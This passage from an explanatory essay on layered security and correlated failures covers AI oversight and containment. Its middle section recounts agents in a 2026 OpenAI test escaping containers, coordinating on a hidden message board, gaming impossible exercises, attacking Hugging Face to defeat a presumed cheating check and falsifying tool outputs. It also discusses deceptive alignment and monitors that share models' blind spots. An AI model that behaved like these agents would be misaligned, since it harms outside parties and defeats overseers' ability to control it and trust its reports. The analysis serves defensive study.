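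No other choice of worst layer would make the formula match the table. Even if that layer stopped nothing, the formula would give only 0.45 percent when ρ is 0.3, while the table gives 0.8 percent.

The adjusted figure of 8.2 percent also violates the best-layer bound. If human reviewers miss only 5 percent of these attacks, no more than 5 percent can get past all four layers. The formula exceeds this bound when ρ is above about 0.72. Using the best layer's rate instead would keep the result within the bound, but ρ would still be a guess.

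Patil justifies the 5 percent figure by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but reviewers cannot catch a case that was never flagged. If the three automated layers fail independently, all three miss 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.9 percent, of attacks. Reviewers would probably never see those, so at least 0.9 percent would succeed. That is 20 times Patil's figure for independent layers.

Elsewhere in the paper Patil proposes an upper limit on the joint rate, based on how much information each pair of layers shares:

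P(all fail) ≤ p1 × p2 × … × pn × exp(sum of ω × h over all pairs)

Here ω is the overlap between two layers, from 0 to 1, and h is √(pi × (1 − pi) × pj × (1 − pj)). This limit is wrong. If two identical layers each miss the same 10 percent of attacks, their joint miss rate is 10 percent, but the formula caps it at 1.1 percent. For CivicShield's four layers, the limit would be about 0.1 percent even with complete overlap, which contradicts the 8.2 percent in Patil's own table.

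The simulation in Patil's paper suggests that the overlap between layers is substantial, although Patil argues that it should be small because the layers borrow ideas from different fields, such as network security and immunology. The simulation tested simplified versions of four automated layers on 416 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. The semantic firewall alone detected 70.9 percent, and all the layers together detected 71.2 percent. The anomaly detector flagged 16.8 percent, or about 70 requests, but the firewall had missed only about one of them. If those two layers had failed independently, they would together have detected about 76 percent.

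The anomaly detector uses the semantic firewall's score for how hostile each message looks, so the two layers' different origins in biology and network security do little to make them independent.

Neither adjustment accounts for an attacker who chooses the case. The four rates describe a single family of attacks and stay fixed even as the attacker learns. Patil says that the estimates need testing and that the best strategy for an adaptive attacker is an open problem. Patil also says that an attacker who first studied the defenses over several sessions would be the hardest to stop.

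One calculation in the paper does avoid the independence assumption. The simulated layers missed 27.1 percent of all the harmful test cases. Patil gave 30 of the missed cases to a small language model, which complied with 26 of them, or 86.7 percent. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of

0.271 × 0.867 = 0.235

or 23.5 percent. This multiplication is legitimate even if the layers are dependent, because Patil measured the model's compliance only on cases that had already got past the other layers. The sample is small and the model has little safety training, so the number says little about leading AI models.

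## When the AI system is the one searching for gaps

Layers against misuse are meant to stop a person from getting harmful help from a model. Developers also need layers against the model itself, especially when it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can try a route, read the error message and try another. If many copies run at once, one copy's discovery can help the rest. An agent can therefore have the same repeated attempts, feedback and retained progress that let the thief open the five-dial safe in about 500 tries.

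An AI system can search for gaps in its defenses without malice. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report on a later incident that it did not intend to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent attacked an internal software service to try to get online. The attempt failed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent had any aim beyond finishing the spreadsheet.

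Deceptive alignment would be more worrying. A deceptively aligned system has aims its developers would reject, and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. An agent that is only trying to finish a task may stop searching for gaps once it has a permitted way to finish it. A deceptive system would also search for gaps in the tests, so passing them would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

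Developers use alignment techniques to make a system behave as they intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

They examined seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
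- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then adjust it.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
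- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined work to train a stronger system.

Dung and Mai asked whether each technique relies on something that any of seven conditions would remove. RLHF, for example, relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, so it may fail once a model knows far more than its raters. Collusion between AI systems does not threaten RLHF, because all the feedback comes from people.

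| Condition | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Deceptive alignment is strong and appears early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
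| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behavior in many areas | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training generalizes dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

They left three entries open: whether debate would cost too much, and whether Scientist AI is exposed to capability jumps or collusion.

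Dangerous generalization is the most widely shared failure condition. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five failure conditions, largely because all three fit into the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ from these three, but they are expensive, so a company racing its competitors may not use them. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

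The table records theoretical judgments, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. It also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so a technique with two probable failure modes could be worse than one with five unlikely ones. Some of the judgments are debatable too. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Still, anyone who wants to multiply the failure rates of RLHF and RLAIF would first have to explain why these five conditions don't matter.

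### Errors that language models share

Researchers have measured a narrower kind of dependence, in which different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

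This matters when one model checks another. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10 percent of four-option questions, and that the second flags any answer that differs from its own. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, a wrong answer gets past the check with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.0033

Now suppose that the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that they then agree 60 percent of the time:

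0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

The checker is as accurate as before, but nine times as many errors get past it. The figure of one half is invented.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. Part of the benefit of weak-to-strong training came from the weaker supervisor knowing things the stronger model did not, so a supervisor with the same blind spots would help less.

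Both studies rely mainly on models' answers to test questions. A reviewer has to spot dangerous actions, which is a different task, and the overlap could be larger or smaller there.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI describes these layers:

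| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| A separate container for each agent | Agents exchanged messages through a service that they could all reach, and some broke out of their containers |
| No direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through the same service |
| Security monitoring | It produced alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |
| Incident responders | They let the first test run continue, then repaired the service after the second alert |
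| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | OpenAI had concentrated this on internal coding, not on research tests |
| Misuse classifiers and other production safeguards | OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full abilities |

The shared service supplied software packages so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the internet. Many test runs used the same credential for it. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet therefore both depended on the same piece of software.

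Agents had been leaving each other notes there since May. In late June some of them gained administrator access to the service, and on July 4 their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, erased the notes and removed the shared credential from new runs. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again, using flaws nobody had known about. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to start the attack.

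Some of what the agents had gained remained after the notes were erased. The research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this sort of probing. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

The agents also pooled what they learned. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably ruin their own chances.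 METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Lohn's estimates of how many layers a defender needs assumed that attackers do not share knowledge in this way.

Most of the agents on the board had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer anyway. But they believed there was another layer of defense, a scorer that would read their records and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could defeat it, but OpenAI ran no such check.

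Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert there on July 19, and investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

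OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. After the June 27 alert, staff had traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board and advised that there was no need to stop it.

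There is little evidence of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning contradicts Fortune's further claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

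METR had to leave much of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it. These are unusually bad conditions for using one model to check another, so METR's counts of motives and of attempts to deceive humans are less certain than its quotations.

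### Misconfiguration or search

OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents combined. Other failures also fit this explanation. OpenAI had given many runs the same credential and left production safeguards off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that the company also failed to act on several warnings. James Reason would have called most of these failures latent conditions. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI restored its production instructions and software setup, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

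The other reading is that capable agents will find a way through if one exists. OpenAI also supports this reading, warning that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. The agents in this case found new flaws within about a day of the restart. They were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, and attempts to probe the environment became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

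The readings are compatible, because people left the gaps and agents searched until they had connected them. On the present evidence, misconfiguration explains why the gaps existed better than it explains how they lined up. How they lined up matters for predicting the next incident. If it was by chance, repairing a few gaps should make a repeat very unlikely. But if the agents connected the gaps by searching, they may take another route, so the defender has to estimate the best route still open to them.

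To help separate the two readings, researchers could run the same models in an environment with the known faults fixed, using solvable tasks in some runs and impossible ones in others, and vary the time allowed and whether agents can communicate. If the escapes stop, that would favor the first reading. If agents find new routes in different runs, and more of them when they have more time, that would favor the second.

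METR has asked for evidence of this kind after incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants to rerun the models in similar situations, search their training data for earlier cases, and remove parts of that data to see what changes. It could not do this here because OpenAI had locked away the research model. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.

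The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that the setting matters, but it comes from OpenAI's own early tests. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, about seven of the 700 would still remain, and any one of them could post a working route for the others.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well.

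The month before, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described work on alignment, containment and monitoring safeguards for all stages of training. A safety case that treated these as independent layers would be wrong in several ways.

Monitoring depends partly on alignment. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works well when the model writes down its plans, as the agents did in July. A deceptive model might leave them out, and then its training and the monitor would both fail because of the same hidden aims.

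Monitoring also depends on containment, because an agent that escapes its container may be able to change the records. METR found falsified tool outputs, all apparently small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records. A safety case would have to specify which record the monitor reads and show that an agent cannot alter it.

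Some of the checks depend on similar models. OpenAI has a model review other models' risky actions before they happen, and it is using its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. If the reviewer shares blind spots with the agents, it may approve an action for the same reason the agent proposed it. If the models searching for weaknesses share the reviewer's blind spots, they will miss the cases where it fails.

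OpenAI's main security lesson is that controls should be independent, so that a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls." Independent controls would have helped in July, because one flawed service could not have opened two barriers. But the agents did not need to defeat every control at once. They got past one barrier, kept the access and started on the next, so each extra independent control would have added to their work instead of multiplying it.

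## Design and testing that preserve some independence

Engineers cannot make layers fully independent against someone who studies them, but they can choose layers that fail on different cases and make the attacker's search harder. They also need to test the layers together.

### Three kinds of diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make layers differ:

- Separation: the designer isolates the layers from shared causes of failure, for example by giving each its own power supply. Independence is the best possible result, though designers should not expect to reach it.
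- Forced diversity: the designer makes the layers work in different ways, so that a hard case for one may be easy for another. One intrusion detector might look for known attacks and another for unusual activity.
- Tailored diversity: the designer finds out where one layer is weak and picks another that is strong there. For example, one hardware component might be most reliable in heat and its backup in cold.

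With forced or tailored diversity, layers can do better than independent ones, as in the earlier example of password and file attacks. But a buyer who wants this may have to pass over the best individual products. Suppose that the two types of attack are again equally common, and that the buyer can choose among three detectors that fail independently within each type:

| Detector | Misses password attacks | Misses file attacks | Average |
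|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| C | 25% | 4% | 14.5% |

A and B have the best averages individually, but together they miss 1.4 percent of attacks, while A and C miss 0.6 percent. If the attacker always picks the type of attack that works better against the pair, A and B miss 2.7 percent and A and C miss 0.7 percent.

Diversity against one threat may do nothing against another. Littlewood and Strigini's example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites:

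| Threat | Effect of having 13 servers in different places |
|---|---|
| Fires and floods | The servers fail almost independently |
| An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each | About 13 times the work |
| An attacker who floods the servers with traffic from hijacked computers | May disable all of them about as easily as one |
| An attacker who finds a flaw that all of them share | Little more work than for one server |
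| An attacker who can corrupt the whole set through any one server | More servers to choose from |

### Measurements of antivirus products

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, measured how much protection a second or third antivirus product adds. They used 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected in 2008. VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, checked the files daily for up to 30 days. Bishop and colleagues dropped the six worst of 32 products to avoid exaggerating the benefit, then examined every combination of the other 26:

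| Products used together | Possible combinations | Combinations that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 325 | 80 (25%) |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 (52%) |
| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 (87%) |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | All |

Using several products also shortened the time a user was at risk from a new file, because the user only had to wait for the fastest company to respond.

Many products also shared weaknesses. Of the 325 pairs, 131 missed between 0.1 and 1 percent of the daily checks. None of the 26 products missed as many as 10 percent on its own, so a pair with independent failures would miss 0.1 percent only if each product missed at least 1 percent. Only ten products missed that many, and they form 45 pairs. At least 86 of the 131 pairs therefore missed more checks than they would have if their failures were independent.

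*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the same files with all 32 products. Only 163 of the 496 possible pairs did better than the best single product, so a buyer who chose two at random would usually have been better off with the best product alone. But some weak products complemented strong ones. Of the 84 pairs that combined one of the six worst products with one of the 14 best, 11 missed nothing.

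A perfect record on 1,599 files still allows a true miss rate as high as 0.19 percent at 95 percent confidence, even if the files were a random, independent sample. The record is weaker evidence than that because many of the files were variants of each other. Gashi and colleagues could group 1,054 of the files into 81 families.

The study also tested only the part of each product that recognizes known malware. Its results do not apply to an attacker who tests a new file against the same products and keeps changing it until none of them detects it.

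Bishop and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because they had no harmless files. The number depends on how the defender combines the products. Suppose that each detector misses 10 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate files, and that all these errors are independent:

| Rule | Attacks missed | Legitimate files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 10% | 1% |
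| Block if either of two raises an alarm | 1% | 2% |
| Block only if both of two raise an alarm | 19% | 0.01% |
| Block if at least two of three raise an alarm | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Algaith (2017), in *Technical Report*, assessed pairs of intrusion detectors in settings that favor detection and in settings that favor legitimate traffic. In the simulations in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024), the best number of malware scanners was three to seven.

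Every extra product also adds complexity, since somebody has to install, update and monitor it. It can give attackers a new way in. For example, a scanner has to open suspicious files, so an attacker may be able to take over the computer with a file that exploits a flaw in the scanner.

### Removing the attacker's advantages

A defender can deny an attacker feedback by giving the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer stopped the attempt. Staff can still see the real reason in a private log. The attacker will usually learn whether the whole attempt worked, but not which part to change. This doesn't help if the attacker can study a copy of the system. Identical refusals also give honest users less useful error messages, so a customer whose payment fails may not know whether to correct the address or call the bank.

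Detection undoes an attacker's progress only if a complete repair follows. If staff discover a stolen password, they have to change it, end any sessions the intruder opened and look for anything the intruder left behind. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access in July because old key material still worked. Some defenders also rebuild their machines from a clean copy on a schedule, which can remove intruders nobody has noticed. However, if the same tool rebuilds every machine, an attacker who controls that tool also controls all the machines.

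Limiting attempts makes a search expensive only if new identities are expensive. Suppose that 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past every layer, and that a website closes an account after 20 failures. The attacker then needs about 500 accounts on average, which cost $500 at $1 each or $10,000 at $20 each. If accounts are free, the limit only slows the attacker down.

An attacker can also exploit such limits to lock out legitimate users. If a router disables its PIN feature after ten wrong guesses, anyone within range can disable it on purpose.

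### Randomization and security games

A defender who cannot protect every route at once can choose at random which ones to protect, so that the attacker cannot predict which will be unprotected. The probabilities should depend on what is at stake. Researchers calculate them using a security game, in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker observes them and picks the best target.

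Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal would cause $30 million of damage at terminal A and $10 million at terminal B. The patrol prevents any attack where it is present, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the patrol is at A with probability p, the expected damage is

30 × (1 − p) million dollars from an attack on A

10 × p million dollars from an attack on B

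The best p makes these equal, because otherwise the attacker would pick the terminal with the higher figure. Solving 30 × (1 − p) = 10 × p gives p = 0.75:

| Patrol schedule | Expected damage at A | Expected damage at B | Result if the attacker picks the best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| A and B on alternate days, and the attacker knows which | $30 million on B's days | $10 million on A's days | $30 million |
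| A or B with equal probability | $15 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| A with probability 0.75 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

The last schedule limits the expected damage to $7.5 million even if the defender is wrong about what the attacker wants. A defender who knows more about the attacker can do better but takes a risk. If the attacker values the two terminals equally, guarding A slightly more than half the time will send the attacker to B, where the expected damage is about $5 million. But if the attacker actually prefers A, the expected damage is almost $15 million.

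Randomizing patrols helps only if the attacker has to choose a target before seeing where the patrol is. An attacker who can wait in terminal A until the patrol goes to B will still cause $30 million of damage.

Software designers can apply the same idea. Littlewood and Strigini mention a proposal to choose at random among equivalent programs when installing a system, so that attackers cannot expect every installation to have the same flaw. The owner then has to maintain several programs instead of one.

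### The Los Angeles airport deployment

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport started using software based on a security game to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they began using it for dog patrols in the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the software in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Police had previously alternated the checkpoints, so a driver who saw one open today could expect it to be closed tomorrow.

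ARMOR models several types of attacker, such as a well-funded group and an amateur, using estimates of how likely each type is and what it would gain at each target. It calculates the best probabilities for the police, then uses them to draw a random schedule. Officers can override the schedule, but the program warns them if they force a very unlikely choice or forbid a very likely one.

Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule would do better than six teams that went to each terminal with equal probability. But they scored both schedules with the same estimates ARMOR had used to find its own, so with equal numbers of teams, ARMOR's schedule could not have scored lower. The comparison shows how much the police would gain if the estimates are right, but it doesn't test the estimates.

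*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the evidence, including laboratory games in which people tried to rob pirates of their gold. Two of the four researchers who wrote it had helped develop ARMOR. ARMOR's schedules protected the gold better than schedules based on equal probabilities in every condition, including when players could not observe the defense perfectly. These results are better evidence than the calculations, although the players were not terrorists.

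The results from the airport itself are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at the checkpoints, which Taylor and colleagues considered encouraging. But nobody knows how many weapons got through or whether any of the drivers planned an attack. A comparison with earlier years would not isolate the effect of randomization either, because a larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one. The review included no measure of deterrence or of ARMOR's cost.

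Taylor and colleagues also acknowledged that errors in the estimated gains and losses could change the schedule. They found that quadrupling every loss from a successful attack barely changed the schedule, but this is a fairly weak test because the losses keep the same proportions. In the two-terminal example, losses of $120 million and $40 million would also give a probability of 0.75, but raising only terminal B's loss to $30 million would lower it to 0.5.

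Pita, John and colleagues write in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that many standard assumptions in security games do not suit human attackers.

### Testing the layers together

Testers can avoid assuming independence, as Patil did in one calculation for CivicShield, by measuring each layer on the attacks that got past the layers before it. Suppose they send 1,000 malicious emails to a company with three layers:

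| Layer | Miss rate when tested alone | Attacks that reach it | Attacks that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Scanner on employees' computers | 10% | 100 | 40 |
| Network monitor | 20% | 40 | 20 |

Multiplying the separate miss rates predicts that two of 1,000 attacks will succeed, but 20 do. The filter misses 10 percent of the attacks. The scanner misses 40 percent of those that reach it, because the filter has already removed the easy ones, and the monitor misses half of what is left. Multiplying 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 gives the correct answer, 2 percent.

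The 2 percent figure still depends on the mix of emails, so the testers should also report results for each type of attack. An adaptive red team, whose members play the attacker and change their methods as they learn, should do the same and be free to go around the layers, for instance by deceiving the help desk or attacking a supplier.

A red team's result means little without the team's budget, which includes the number and skill of the testers, their hours and money, the number of attempts allowed, and what they know beforehand. Finding no breach in ten hours is much weaker evidence of security than finding none in a thousand.

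Live tests have limits even with a large budget. Taylor and colleagues point out that some security staff have to know about a test in advance so that nobody harms the testers. They add that testers often cannot repeat a test, and that a single test is probably unrepresentative. The same problems affect force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants.

Test results also go out of date. In the antivirus data, one product stopped detecting 586 files it had previously caught. Gashi and colleagues suggest that companies may have deleted detection rules that caused false alarms. Defenders should therefore repeat old attacks and try new ones whenever a layer changes, somebody publishes a way around it, or attackers get better tools.

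### What a defensible claim contains

After such tests, a company should not claim that its three layers fail together once in a million attacks. It can make a narrower claim that others can check. For a company protecting payroll records, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Two experienced intruders who have an ordinary employee's account and a copy of the company's software |
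| Budget | 200 hours each and $5,000 |
| Cheapest known route | Persuade the help desk to reset an administrator's password, which takes 15 hours including preparation |
| Chance of response in time | Staff shut the intruders out before they reached the records in 14 of 20 trials of this route |
| Period | Until the company changes a layer or six months pass, whichever comes first |

The 15 hours is an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because somebody may find a quicker route. The response rate is 70 percent, but with only 20 trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 46 to 88 percent. If the trials resemble real attacks, an attacker who takes this route has about a 30 percent chance of reaching the records. Multiplying that figure by the layers' miss rates would count the layers twice, because the intruders in the trials had already faced every layer on the route.

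To turn the claim into a yearly risk, the company also has to estimate how many such attackers it will face each year. Three a year, all using this route, would mean about 0.9 successful attacks a year on average. Training the help desk to refuse such requests would block the route, but the red team would then have to find the next cheapest one before the company could make a new claim.
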